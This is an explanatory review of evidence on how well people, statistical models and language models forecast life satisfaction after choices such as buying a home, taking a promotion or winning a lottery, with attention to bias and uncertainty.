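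The last two rows divide the buyers by what they had earlier said in the survey was important to them. Odermatt and Stutzer compared the weight each person gave to income, success at work, fulfilling their potential and being able to afford things with the weight they gave to family, friends, helping others and social or political involvement. They called the half who leaned more towards the first set "extrinsically oriented", here meaning roughly materialistic.

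Before moving, the materialistic buyers expected their life satisfaction to rise by 0.522 points, but five years later it was only 0.031 points above their baseline. The other buyers expected a gain of 0.191 points and gained 0.237. The overestimate seems to come entirely from people with materialistic aims.

The estimate is rough, however. The sample had 399 materialistic buyers and 282 others, but the errors in that column come only from those whose yearly interview fell in the months before the move. The two groups' errors differed by 0.537 points, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true difference could be as small as 0.1 or close to a full point.

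### Young optimists and old pessimists

Forecasts of life satisfaction are also wrong in a way unrelated to any particular goal. Schwandt (2015), in *Unmet Aspirations as an Explanation for the Age U-shape in Wellbeing*, matched 132,609 forecasts from the German panel to the same people's ratings five years later. People in their twenties overestimated their future satisfaction by about 0.7 points. The overestimate shrank steadily after age 30 and became an underestimate at 55, which reached 0.31 points by 68.

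The pattern was similar for men and women and in East and West Germany. People with less education had average errors closer to zero because their overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but their individual forecasts were further off.

The age pattern held throughout the period, but the general level of optimism rose and fell. Forecasts made from 1991 to 1993 and from 1998 to 2002 overestimated later satisfaction by almost 0.3 points more than those made in between, at every age. Schwandt traces the earlier rise to East Germans who had believed Chancellor Helmut Kohl's promises of prosperity after reunification, and the later one to West Germans who had invested in a booming stock market. These people may have been right about how being richer would feel, but they were wrong to expect it. The survey asked only about overall satisfaction, so it also cannot show how much of the age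 pattern comes from misjudging future circumstances and how much from misjudging how those circumstances would feel.

*Forecasting life satisfaction across adulthood* (Lang, Weiß and colleagues, 2013) found the same pessimism among older people in this panel. It also found that those who underestimated their future satisfaction were less likely to become disabled or die over the following decade or more. If pessimism protected their health, an adviser that corrected it might do harm.

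But someone who unexpectedly falls ill will probably be less satisfied than she predicted and is also more likely to die, so illness could produce the link even if pessimism had no effect. *No Benefit in Seeing a Dark Future?* (2016) therefore reanalyses the data with an added control for people's health at the end of the forecast period.

An adviser could use the age pattern to better forecast how satisfied someone will be, but it would not help much with a decision. Suppose the engineer is 25 and expects to rate her life 8.2 with the director's post and 7.8 without it. Subtracting 0.7 from each gives 7.5 and 7.1, so her forecast is still 0.4 higher with the post. To change the advice, the adviser would need evidence that she overestimates how much the post would add to her satisfaction.

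### Reaching wealth, fame and relationship goals

Niemiec, Ryan and Deci (2009), in *The path taken*, studied what happens when people reach the larger aims that a career often serves, such as money or recognition. They surveyed 147 graduates of two American colleges one year and two years after graduation. The graduates rated how important seven life goals were and how far they had attained each. The researchers classed personal growth, close relationships, community involvement and physical health as intrinsic goals, and money, fame and an appealing image as extrinsic ones.

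Graduates who valued intrinsic goals more tended to report having attained more of them a year later, and the same was true of extrinsic goals. Attaining intrinsic goals went with higher well-being, a combination of life satisfaction, self-esteem and positive feelings (standardised coefficient 0.77, where 0 means no link). Attaining extrinsic goals had no link with well-being (0.00), and people who had attained more of them reported more anxiety, negative feelings and physical symptoms (0.38).

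Niemiec and colleagues then looked at changes over the year. Progress on intrinsic goals was associated with rising well-being (0.63), but progress on extrinsic goals was not (−0.02). They attribute the difference to three psychological needs: acting by one's own choice, feeling competent and feeling close to others. Graduates who progressed on intrinsic goals reported that these needs were better met, which statistically accounted for most of their gain in well-being.

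Among the extrinsic goals, attained wealth had almost no raw correlation with life satisfaction (0.01), while attained fame and image had small positive correlations (0.20 and 0.24). The link between extrinsic goals and well-being disappeared when the model also accounted for intrinsic goals.

Few of the graduates can have been rich or famous, either. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their attainment of wealth at 2.30 and of fame at 2.19 on average, so the study mostly compares people who had made no progress toward these goals with people who had made a little. A graduate in a good mood may also rate her friendships, personal growth and life satisfaction more highly, which alone would produce some of the correlation.

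In a statement from the University of Rochester (2009), Deci said that people believe attaining their goals will benefit them, and that the study shows this is not true of all goals. But the researchers never asked the graduates how satisfied they expected to be. The results suggest that wealth brings little satisfaction at that age, and a graduate who expected little would have been right.

Sheldon and colleagues (2010), whom Odermatt and Stutzer cite, did collect forecasts in an experiment. They randomly assigned people to spend four weeks pursuing either an extrinsic goal, such as earning some extra money, or an intrinsic one. Only the participants who cared most about money, success and image overestimated how good it would feel to achieve extrinsic goals. That fits the result for home buyers, though the experiment covered weeks instead of years.

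### Which goals people overrate

The strongest evidence that people overestimate how satisfied a goal will make them is for buying a home, but it applies only to people who move in order to own, especially those with materialistic aims. Newlyweds may slightly overestimate how satisfied marriage will make them. People who separate or are about to move between rented homes show no error on average. For wealth and fame, the evidence is a finding that attaining them brings young graduates little satisfaction and a four-week experiment on much smaller goals.

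None of these studies followed people through a promotion, so the engineer's goal is not on either list. The tenure study in Texas came closest, but it compared different people rather than following the same people over time. The study of home buyers gives an adviser a reason to ask her why she wants the post. If she mainly wants the salary and the title, the adviser has some reason to doubt a hopeful forecast, though the evidence comes from people who bought houses. The home-buyer findings are hardest to apply if she wants the post to use her abilities fully, because Odermatt and Stutzer counted fulfilling one's potential as a materialistic aim, while Niemiec and colleagues put personal growth among the goals linked to higher well-being.

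## Other people's experience as a forecast

The engineer has never been a director, but many other people have, and an adviser could start from how they feel. Psychologists call it surrogation when people predict their own reaction from the report of someone who has had the experience. This avoids many of the errors in people's own forecasts, because the engineer doesn't have to imagine the job or guess how quickly she would get used to it. A director who rates her life today has had time to adapt, and her rating reflects the leaking roof and the budget meetings as well as the title.

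### One stranger's report

In 2009, Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth, Rebecca Eyre and Timothy Wilson tested surrogation on speed dates. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes how 33 female students each spent five minutes with one of eight men. Before the date, some saw the man's photograph and a short profile, which according to Time gave details such as his height, home town and favourite film. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman then predicted how much she would enjoy the date. Those who had seen only the rating were off by about half as much as those who had seen the photograph and profile.

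In the other experiment, 88 students each wrote a story and expected an evaluator to use it to class them as one of three personality types, from the flattering A to the unflattering C. Half read full descriptions of the types before predicting how they would feel. The other half learned only how one other student had felt on being classed as a C. All 88 were then classed as a C, and the students who knew the other student's reaction had predicted their own with 63% less error than those who had read the descriptions.

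Most of the women wrongly believed that the profile was the better basis for a forecast, 75% for the date they had just been on and 84% for a future date. Lambert (2010), in *Pleasure by Proxy*, adds that both groups wanted the profile next time. A separate group of 63 students, who only heard about the personality experiment, made the same mistake about it.

The speed-dating result has a weakness besides its size. After each woman made her forecast, the researchers gave her the information she had not yet seen, so every woman knew the stranger's rating before her date. Reading that somebody else gave the date 80 out of 100 may make a woman enjoy it more, so some of the rating's accuracy could come from its influence on the women who read it.

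*My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) describes an earlier experiment that suggests why surrogation works. Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson (2006) gave people a prize and then a tedious task. People who knew what the prize was predicted their feelings badly, apparently because they pictured the prize and forgot about the task. Those who knew only how an earlier participant had felt predicted well, since that person had done the task too.

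### From a speed date to a career

The speed-dating study differs from the engineer's decision in several ways. The two women meet the same man for five minutes each, but no two directors' posts are the same, and a director in another firm may have a better boss or a smaller budget. Directors also applied for their jobs and were chosen, whereas the researchers decided who met whom. Finally, the women needed to forecast only how much they would enjoy the date. The engineer needs to compare two jobs, and a director who rates her life 7.8 cannot say how she would have rated it if she had stayed an engineer.

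In a blog post that takes its title from their paper, *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Bownds (2009) quotes Gilbert's team as saying that surrogation predicts better than imagination when people differ little and imagine badly, and worse when they differ a lot and imagine well. They add that nobody knows which is more typical of everyday life. Most people would enjoy the same five minutes with a charming stranger, but they surely differ more in how much they would enjoy managing forty staff.

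People believed that friends' reports were more useful than strangers', but the two were equally useful, according to a grant summary from the US National Science Foundation. National Geographic, by contrast, suggests that friends should make better guides than the strangers in the experiments. The grant summary also reports that the main results held up in a Korean sample. How recent a report is may matter more than who gives it. Gilbert told Lambert that people remember past happiness poorly but answer correctly when asked "how happy are you right now?" The engineer should therefore ask a director how she feels this week rather than whether the promotion made her happier.

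A person who learns how others felt may still discount it when predicting her own happiness. Walsh and Ayton asked people to imagine having an illness for a year and to predict their happiness on a scale from 1 to 9. One group read only a description of kidney disease and dialysis. Another read only that ten patients with the condition had an average happiness of 6.5, without being told what the condition was. A third group got both. Among the 591 people in the analysis, those given only the average made the highest predictions, those given only the description made the lowest, and those given both fell in between, so the description led people to discount what patients had reported. Even those given only the average predicted that they would be less happy than the patients.

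Walsh and Ayton could not give participants kidney disease to test their forecasts, so they treated 6.5 as the right answer. Their study therefore shows how far people trust surrogates, not whether the surrogates are right. Still, the engineer is in the position of the third group, since she inevitably knows something about the job. An adviser could make a forecast from directors' reports alone and show it to her next to her own. She could then see how much she had discounted the reports and consider whether she had a reason to.

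### Why directors' ratings mislead

An adviser with access to surveys could average the ratings of thousands of directors instead of relying on one, who might be unusually cheerful. But averaging doesn't correct for how directors as a group already differed from other engineers before their promotion.

Suppose directors in her industry rate their lives 7.8 on average and engineers who never became directors rate theirs 7.2. The difference has two parts:

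directors' average − engineers' average = effect of the post on the directors + difference there would have been anyway

People who become directors may have been healthier, more confident or better paid to begin with. If they would have averaged 7.6 as engineers, the post added only 0.2 of the 0.6-point difference, and the other 0.4 came from advantages they already had. An adviser that promised the engineer a 0.6-point gain would be counting the effect of those advantages as an effect of the post.

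A survey of directors also leaves out those who gave up the job. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new directors step down within three years, and that they rated their lives 6.3 on average before leaving, while those who stayed average 7.8. The average for everyone who took the post is then 0.8 × 7.8 + 0.2 × 6.3, or 7.5. If the whole group would have averaged 7.6 as engineers, taking the post made them slightly less satisfied overall, although the directors still in the job look very content.

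Statisticians can reduce the problem by comparing directors with engineers of the same age, pay and education, but they cannot match people on anything the surveys did not record. They can also follow the same people through a promotion, as the German panel studies did with marriage and home buying. This removes the effect of differences that stay constant, but not of changes already under way, such as the rise in home buyers' satisfaction before they moved. Similarly, firms may tend to promote people whose lives are going well.

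Random selection removes both kinds of difference. If a lottery decided which of two hundred applicants became directors, the winners and losers would be alike on average in everything except the post. Firms don't appoint directors that way, but two large studies examined big changes in people's lives that were partly decided by chance.

### Letting a coin decide

In 2013, the economist Steven Levitt set up a website for people who could not make up their minds. They chose a question, such as whether to quit their job, and tossed a virtual coin, with one side for making the change and the other for leaving things as they were. Levitt analysed 22,511 tosses. Two and six months later, he asked people what they had done and how happy they were on a scale from 1 to 10.

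The coin did not bind anyone, but it had an influence. On decisions that independent raters had classed as important, people whose coin told them to change were about 11 percentage points more likely to do so. Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, used this to estimate the effect of the change itself:

effect of changing = difference in happiness between the two coin results ÷ difference in the share who changed

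Six months after an important decision, people whose coin toss had come up for change were about 0.24 points happier than those whose toss had come up for staying put. Only about one in nine had acted differently because of the coin, so if the whole difference comes from them, they gained an average of 0.24 ÷ 0.112, or about 2.15 points each. The table shows results from this method and from a simple comparison of people who changed and people who didn't, adjusted for traits such as age and income.

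| Decision, after six months | Plain comparison | Coin-based estimate | Standard error of coin-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | +1.01 | +2.15 | 0.65 |
| Quitting a job | +1.89 | +5.20 | 2.31 |
| Ending a relationship | +0.28 | +2.70 | 1.26 |
| Going back to school | +0.95 | +0.01 | 1.28 |
| Less important decisions | +0.19 | −0.08 | 0.19 |

The plain comparison and the coin-based estimate can differ a lot. Across all decisions, people who had made a change were 0.45 points happier after two months than those who hadn't, but the coin-based estimate was only 0.04. An adviser that relied on the plain comparison would have attributed to the changes a difference that came mostly from who made them. For important decisions at six months, the plain comparison was too low, so an adviser cannot correct such comparisons by always lowering them.

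Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. People who are truly torn should do about equally well either way, but these people did better if they changed. In the journal version of *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) adds that people assigned by the coin toss to change were also more satisfied with their decisions and more willing to make them again.

The direction of the result is more believable than its size. A gain of 2.15 points would be far larger than the 1.24 points that Germans lost in the first year after the death of a spouse. Given the standard error, the gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.4 points. For quitting a job, it could be anywhere from 0.7 to 9.7 points, on a scale that spans nine. The two-month estimate for moving home was 56 points because Levitt divided by the coin's effect on whether people moved, which was close to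 zero.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies any other effect the coin had on happiness. The method assumes that the toss affects happiness only through the decision. If being told to change raised people's happiness by just 0.1 points, whatever they then did, the estimate would rise by 0.9. Missing answers are another concern. Levitt had 13,935 completed surveys after two months and 8,159 after six. He also surveyed friends and relatives of some participants. Their answers suggested that people who obeyed the coin were more likely to reply, which may account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on decisions. He found no sign that happy people replied more often after one coin result than after the other.

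The participants were mostly young, well educated and fond of Levitt's popular books and podcast. More importantly, the estimate applies only to people so undecided that a coin toss could sway them. The engineer says she wants the director's post, so she isn't one of them. If she were torn about leaving her firm, the study would give her some reason to go, though six months may be too short for the novelty of a new job to wear off. The closest question on the site to applying for a promotion was whether to ask for a raise. Its estimate was −1.1 with a standard error of 0.8, which is too imprecise to show whether asking helped or hurt.

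### Lottery winners years later

If the director's salary is a large part of the attraction, studies of lottery winners can show what money does on its own. The best-known one, by Philip Brickman and colleagues in 1978, compared 22 winners in Illinois with 22 people from the same areas and found no significant difference in happiness. Many people have concluded from it that winners get completely used to their money.

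*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) had a much larger sample. Statistics Sweden surveyed 3,362 lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw, in a letter that did not mention lotteries. The researchers compared players only with others who had had the same chance of winning each prize. In one lottery, for instance, they matched each big winner with non-winners of the same sex and birth year who had held the same number of tickets. Most of the evidence comes from prizes of $100,000 to $800,000.

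Each $100,000 of after-tax winnings raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, a small effect of about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, the estimate was 0.058 standard deviations, so the effect showed no sign of fading. This contradicts the belief that people adapt fully to money, at least for life satisfaction. The survey included nobody within five years of a win, so it cannot show whether an early thrill had already worn off.

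The estimates for happiness (0.016) and mental health (0.013) were smaller, and neither was clearly different from zero. Brickman's study, rescaled to the same prize, gives 0.014 for happiness, which is close to the Swedish estimate. The Swedish survey also found that winners continued to judge their lives more favourably, mainly because they were more satisfied with their finances.

Lindqvist and colleagues also checked how much ordinary comparisons between richer and poorer people mislead about the effect of money on well-being. They spread each prize over 20 years, which turns $100,000 into about $6,000 a year, and compared its effect with the usual link between income and well-being. The two were similar for life satisfaction, but for happiness and mental health the effect of the prize was only about a third as large as the link. Most of the extra happiness of people with higher incomes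 therefore probably comes from something other than income.

By the same conversion, if the director's post paid the engineer $18,000 a year more after tax, the raise would be worth about as much as a $300,000 prize and would increase her life satisfaction by roughly 0.2 points. Statistical uncertainty alone means the increase could be anywhere from under 0.1 to almost 0.4 points. Lottery money is also unearned. Winners tended to work slightly less, and there were hints that they were more satisfied with their spare time, whereas a director gives up spare time to earn her money. The players were Swedish and somewhat older than average, and a prize does not bring the standing that a promotion does.

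### Pay against hours

Lindqvist and colleagues used an earlier German study of commuting to estimate that $100,000 adds about as much to well-being as shortening a daily commute by 25 to 40 minutes. By that measure, the engineer's raise would make up for 75 to 120 extra minutes of commuting a day. The director's post would add two hours to her workday. If an hour at work reduced her well-being as much as an hour on the train, the longer day would cancel the benefit of the raise or slightly outweigh it. This is only a rough guide to the size of the trade-off, because work is probably better than commuting for most engineers and the commuting figures come from a study that didn't assign commutes at random.

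Newer work on income and hours does little to make the forecast more precise. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025) analyses 2.6 billion American social media posts and finds practically no link between household income and expressed happiness once other factors are held constant. That fits the lottery result for happiness. But the analysis compares places rather than individuals, and one of the factors it holds constant is life satisfaction. If higher income makes people happier by making them more satisfied with their lives, the analysis would miss that effect.

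Retirees are at the far end of the range of working hours. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reviews large American surveys in which more than 90% of them are satisfied with their lives, despite lower incomes and declining health. An adviser could easily misuse this figure. It measures how satisfied retirees are, not how retiring changed their satisfaction, and people who can afford to retire and are well enough to answer surveys are not a random sample of workers. It is even weaker evidence about how the engineer would feel going from nine hours a day to eleven in the middle of her career, and neither study followed anyone through a promotion.

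### What an average hides

Suppose someone ran the ideal study and found that becoming a director raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points on average. The table shows two groups of new directors that would each produce this average.

| Share of new directors | Effect if everyone reacts alike | Effect if people differ |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| 40% | +0.2 | 0 |
| 20% | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.2 |

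The adviser can tell the engineer that she will gain a little only if everyone reacts alike. If people differ, that forecast is wrong for every person in the group. Even "you will probably gain" would be false, because only 40% gain, and one in five loses a full point.

An average effect does not show whether the effect differs from person to person. Each person either becomes a director or doesn't, so nobody can compare her satisfaction in both cases. Researchers can instead compare average effects for different kinds of people. Lindqvist and colleagues tested whether the effect of a lottery prize differed by sex, age, income, time since the win and type of prize. They ran 20 tests and found two differences, when chance alone would produce about one. The prize may therefore affect most winners similarly, or its effect may vary with something the researchers did not test. Among home buyers,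 the difference depended on whether people had materialistic aims, which their age and income would not have revealed.

Narrowing the group also makes the comparison less precise. Life satisfaction in the Swedish sample had a standard deviation of 1.93 points, so a comparison of 1,000 directors and 1,000 engineers has a standard error of about 0.09, small enough to detect an effect of 0.2. If the adviser keeps only the 50 people in each group who most resemble the engineer, the standard error rises to 0.39, too large to detect that effect. Machine-learning models are meant to get around this problem by using many traits at once, but they are limited by the same shortage of similar people.

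An adviser with a reliable average for similar moves can tell the engineer, "People who took a post like this ended up slightly more satisfied on average, and some ended up less satisfied." It should not use that average to predict her own satisfaction unless it has evidence on how much the effect varies and who gains. It can also suggest that she ask two or three recently appointed directors how they felt at work yesterday, and that she talk to someone who went back to engineering, who could tell her things that the directors who stayed might not mention.

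## Predicting one person's satisfaction with machine learning and language models

An average for similar moves is a weak guide to how one particular engineer will react, so it would help an adviser to use information about her, such as her answers to a long questionnaire, an interview transcript or years of chat history. A statistical model can predict a life satisfaction rating from questionnaire answers, and a language model can predict one from a written description.

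Researchers mostly score these predictions in two ways. Mean absolute error is the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, in points. R² compares the model with someone who guesses the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

Suppose three people rate their lives 5, 7 and 9, and a model predicts 6, 7 and 8. Its mean absolute error is 0.67. Its squared errors add up to 2, while guessing the average, 7, for everybody gives 8, so R² is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average. Researchers test a model on people it did not see in training, because a flexible model can memorise the answers of the people it was trained on.

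Other scores can make a model look better than it is. In Khan, Hasan and colleagues (2024), the best model correctly classified 93.8% of people in a Danish government survey as contented or not contented. But most of them were contented, so a model could score well while missing many who weren't. The same model scored 73% on macro F1, which gives both groups equal weight.

### What surveys can explain

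*Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of machine learning on well-being, covering more than a million people in Germany, the UK and the US. The researchers compared ordinary linear regression with gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They first gave their models standard facts such as age, income, health and marital status. They then added almost every other survey question, leaving out mental health and other direct questions about well-being.

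| Survey | Standard facts: regression | Standard facts: boosting | All answers: regression | All answers: boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| UK | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| US | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The figures are R² for people not used to train the model. Asking more questions roughly doubled R², while the more sophisticated algorithm added a few hundredths at most. The most useful extra questions were about personality, relationship quality, health and the local area.

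Oparina and colleagues conclude that about 0.30 is the most a model can reach with surveys of this kind. No model could reach 1, because people often give different ratings when asked the same question twice. Based on earlier studies of how stable the answers are, the researchers estimate that 0.30 is about half of what anyone could predict.

An R² of 0.30 still leaves large errors for individuals. Life satisfaction ratings typically have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the errors have a standard deviation of 2.2 × √(1 − 0.3), or about 1.8 points. If the errors follow a bell curve and an adviser predicts 7.4 for the engineer, there is about a two-thirds chance that her rating will be between 5.6 and 9.2. Even at the estimated ceiling, an R² of about 0.6, the errors would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

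Most life choices have far smaller effects. Home buyers in the German panel were 0.1 points above their baseline satisfaction after five years, and even the death of a spouse lowered satisfaction by only 1.24 points in the first year.

An adviser that makes large errors in predicting a person's level of satisfaction could still judge the effect of the director's post correctly, because errors that are the same with and without the post cancel out. But R² barely changes when a model gets such effects wrong. Suppose a choice raises satisfaction by 0.2 points and half the population has made it. The choice then accounts for 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.01, of a total variance of 4.84. Missing the effect completely would lower a model's R² from 0.300 to about 0.298.

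In *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the study, Oparina and colleagues followed the same Germans and Britons over several years. They gave the models both each person's usual circumstances and that year's departures from them. Almost all the most useful predictors were the usual circumstances. The one exception was whether health limited a person's activities. This suggests that the models relied mainly on differences between people, whereas the engineer is asking about a change in her own life. Large changes are rare in any one year, though, so they could matter a lot to the people concerned and still add little to overall accuracy.

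The same version of the study tested predictions of recent feelings. In the American survey, R² ranged from 0.42 to 0.46 for negative feelings on the previous day, such as worry, sadness and pain, and from 0.26 to 0.30 for positive ones. An adviser might therefore predict people's negative feelings better than their positive ones.

All these models predict how satisfied people are now from other answers they gave in the same survey. An adviser can learn someone's current satisfaction by asking, but the engineer can't tell it how satisfied she will be in three years. That is harder to predict because so much can happen in between.

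### Why later outcomes are hard to predict

Sociologists tested predictions over a gap of several years in the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest whose results appeared in 2020. It used a study that had followed thousands of American children since birth. Entrants received the data collected up to age 9 and had to predict outcomes at age 15. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, including eviction and layoffs. Life satisfaction was not one of them, but a forecast of the engineer's satisfaction partly depends on events like these.

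The best entry for predicting school grades had an R² of 0.19, although entrants had 12,942 pieces of information about each child. The best models did only slightly better than a linear regression with four variables that an expert had chosen.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the average squared error of such predictions into two parts:

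prediction error = variation among people who look identical in the data + error in estimating that group's average

Suppose 100 engineers gave the same answers today, and their satisfaction ratings in three years will average 7.4 with a standard deviation of 1.8. An adviser that predicts 7.0 for all of them has an average squared error of 1.8² + 0.4², or 3.40. A perfect algorithm would predict 7.4 and reduce this to 3.24. The typical error would fall only from 1.84 points to 1.80, because the engineers will lead different lives and no algorithm can distinguish between them using identical answers.

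To find the source of this variation, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, many of them chosen because the best model had been badly wrong about the child's grades. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He was attending an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered once his mother brought him back upstairs. Data collected when he was 9 could not have shown that he would make this move.

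In other cases the information existed but the survey did not capture it. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning during a difficult period at home. Another girl, Hennessey, said at 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of the survey's four options. Their relationship was much worse than that, and she later failed eighth grade.

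With Lola and Hennessey, a chatbot could do better than a survey because it can ask follow-up questions and people can answer in their own words. It could not have foreseen Charles's term in the basement. Similarly, an adviser can ask the engineer how she gets on with her manager, but it can't learn from her whether that manager will still be there in two years.

More detail also makes learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 items had only two possible answers, the combinations would far outnumber the people who have ever lived, and the contest's training data covered 2,121 children. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that this shortage of cases could itself explain the weak results, so the contest did not establish how predictable the outcomes are. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, add that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to the information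 at hand, and nobody can rule out that a better question or a larger sample would help.

Newer studies, however, have not found much room for improvement. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 for the same children, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were hard to predict, and even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate procedure usually did little better than a very simple one. The study used about 2,100 families, so the objection about sample size applies to it too. That objection is harder to make against *Births are difficult to predict* (2026), which reports poor predictions of who will have a child even with register data on a whole population.

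### Language models as forecasters

Language models can predict a person's satisfaction without any training on survey ratings, because they have been trained on a great deal of text about marriage, money, illness and work. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on 64,000 people, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. Each model predicted a person's life satisfaction from a profile listing their age, education, job, health, beliefs and country.

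Regression models trained on part of the survey had a mean absolute error of 1.37 points on the rest. The language models' errors ranged from 1.57 for GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3 to 1.80 for Gemma 3. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that actual ratings had a standard deviation of 2.28. If ratings followed a bell curve, guessing the average for everyone would give an error of about 1.8, roughly the same as Gemma's. Part of Gemma's error came from predictions that were too low, averaging 6.0 when people's ratings averaged 7.0. The prompt asked for a rating from 0 to 10, although the survey's scale starts at 1, which may have slightly increased all the language models' errors.

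The models were least accurate for people who rated their lives 4 or lower. They also overestimated the effects of education, unemployment and poor health, and underestimated how much satisfaction goes with feeling free to run one's own life. An adviser with these biases might overvalue the director's title and give too little weight to how much say the engineer would have over her own work.

Accuracy varied by country. GPT-4o mini and LLaMA made their smallest errors in the Netherlands and their largest in Ethiopia. Across 14 countries, Claude 3.5 Haiku's errors were largest in the four from sub-Saharan Africa (Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe), where it greatly overestimated satisfaction. Its errors were smaller in five Latin American countries, where models tend to underestimate satisfaction, and in a mixed group that included Germany, Japan and the US.

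After adjustment for people's individual circumstances, countries' actual average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' predicted averages were mostly within half a point of the American level, so they predicted similar satisfaction for an Ethiopian, a Mexican and an American with the same job and health. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to training text that comes mainly from rich countries with widespread internet access.

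The researchers then told Claude in one sentence that people in sub-Saharan Africa usually report lower satisfaction than people elsewhere. Claude's errors for that region fell substantially, but its predictions also changed for countries in Latin America and elsewhere, which the sentence did not mention. A developer who corrected an adviser for one group of users would therefore have to check whether its predictions for other groups had changed too.

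To test how the models handle unfamiliar facts, researchers in another experiment gave them fabricated papers linking, for example, hearing unicorn voices to higher satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion to lower satisfaction. They then asked about people with habits whose descriptions fell between the two in meaning, such as befriending creatures that speak in riddles. In three of the four models, predicted satisfaction shifted gradually with the similarity of the wording, even though the papers didn't mention these habits. Claude's predictions barely changed. If an adviser reasons this way about an unusual job, its forecast may depend on which familiar jobs the description resembles.

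### Compressed variation

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, repeated the exercise with six newer models and 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. Participants had placed their household's income on a ten-step scale for their country. The table shows how much average satisfaction rose with each step and how widely ratings varied among people on the same step.

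| Source | Rise per income step | Standard deviation within income steps |
|---|---|---|
| People's own ratings | 0.217 | 2.168 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.256 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.262 | 0.898 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.240 | 1.642 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.249 | 0.977 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.239 | 1.021 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.284 | 0.945 |

Every model predicted a steeper rise in satisfaction with income than the survey showed, but only Qwen's estimate fell outside the survey's uncertainty range (0.176 to 0.263). Pataranutaporn and colleagues had found that models underestimate the effect of income, but they held education, health and other circumstances constant, whereas Powdthavee's slopes include the effects of everything that tends to go with a higher income. A model that overestimates the effect of education could therefore produce too steep an overall slope while still underestimating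 the effect of income itself.

Predictions for one person should be spread more narrowly than the actual ratings, because a forecaster who knows only part of what matters should stay close to the average. With an R² of 0.3, ideal predictions would have a standard deviation of 2.2 × √0.3, or about 1.2 points, and most of the models were a little below that. Gemini's wider spread was more like that of the actual ratings, but it could simply mean that its guesses were more extreme than its information justified. Powdthavee's regression models, which were trained on the survey ratings, also produced a narrower spread than the ratings themselves. The narrow spread would be a serious fault if a government used the predictions to count unhappy people.

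Predictions that fall in a narrow range do harm if the user takes hers as a description of her future. An adviser that gives almost everybody a score between 6 and 8 will rarely warn anyone of real misery, though plenty of people rate their lives 3 or 4. The adviser should give the engineer a range along with its best guess.

The models did partly capture which groups' satisfaction varies more. Actual satisfaction varies more among poor people than among rich people, and all six models reproduced that pattern after Powdthavee adjusted for the models' narrower overall spread. Actual ratings also varied about 25% more among unemployed people than among those with jobs, compared with 12% to 38% more in the models' predictions.

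The table compares groups, and a model can predict group results accurately while being wrong about individuals. Shuffling its predictions among people on the same income step would leave the averages and spreads in the table unchanged, but most people would have somebody else's forecast.

### Changing only the income

One of Powdthavee's experiments resembles what the engineer wants from an adviser. He took the profiles of 2,000 people and gave each profile all ten income positions in turn, changing nothing else. Claude Sonnet 5 then predicted satisfaction for the resulting 20,000 profiles. Its predictions rose by an average of 0.154 points per income step, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.148 to 0.161.

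That is an effect forecast, but the survey can't test it. The 2,000 people answered once, with the income they had, so there were no ratings to compare with the predictions for other incomes. If the director's salary moved the engineer up two steps, the adviser could tell her to expect about 0.3 points more satisfaction. But the narrow interval shows only that Claude responds consistently to a number in a profile. It would be just as narrow if the true effect were zero or twice as large.

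The actual slope of 0.217 isn't the right answer either, because it compares different people, who differ in more than income. Studies of lottery winners were designed to remove those other differences. Some of the altered profiles also describe unlikely lives, and one might combine the highest income in the country with an unskilled job and a year in which the family often went without food. A real rise in income also changes other things. The engineer's, for example, would come with two more hours of work a day.

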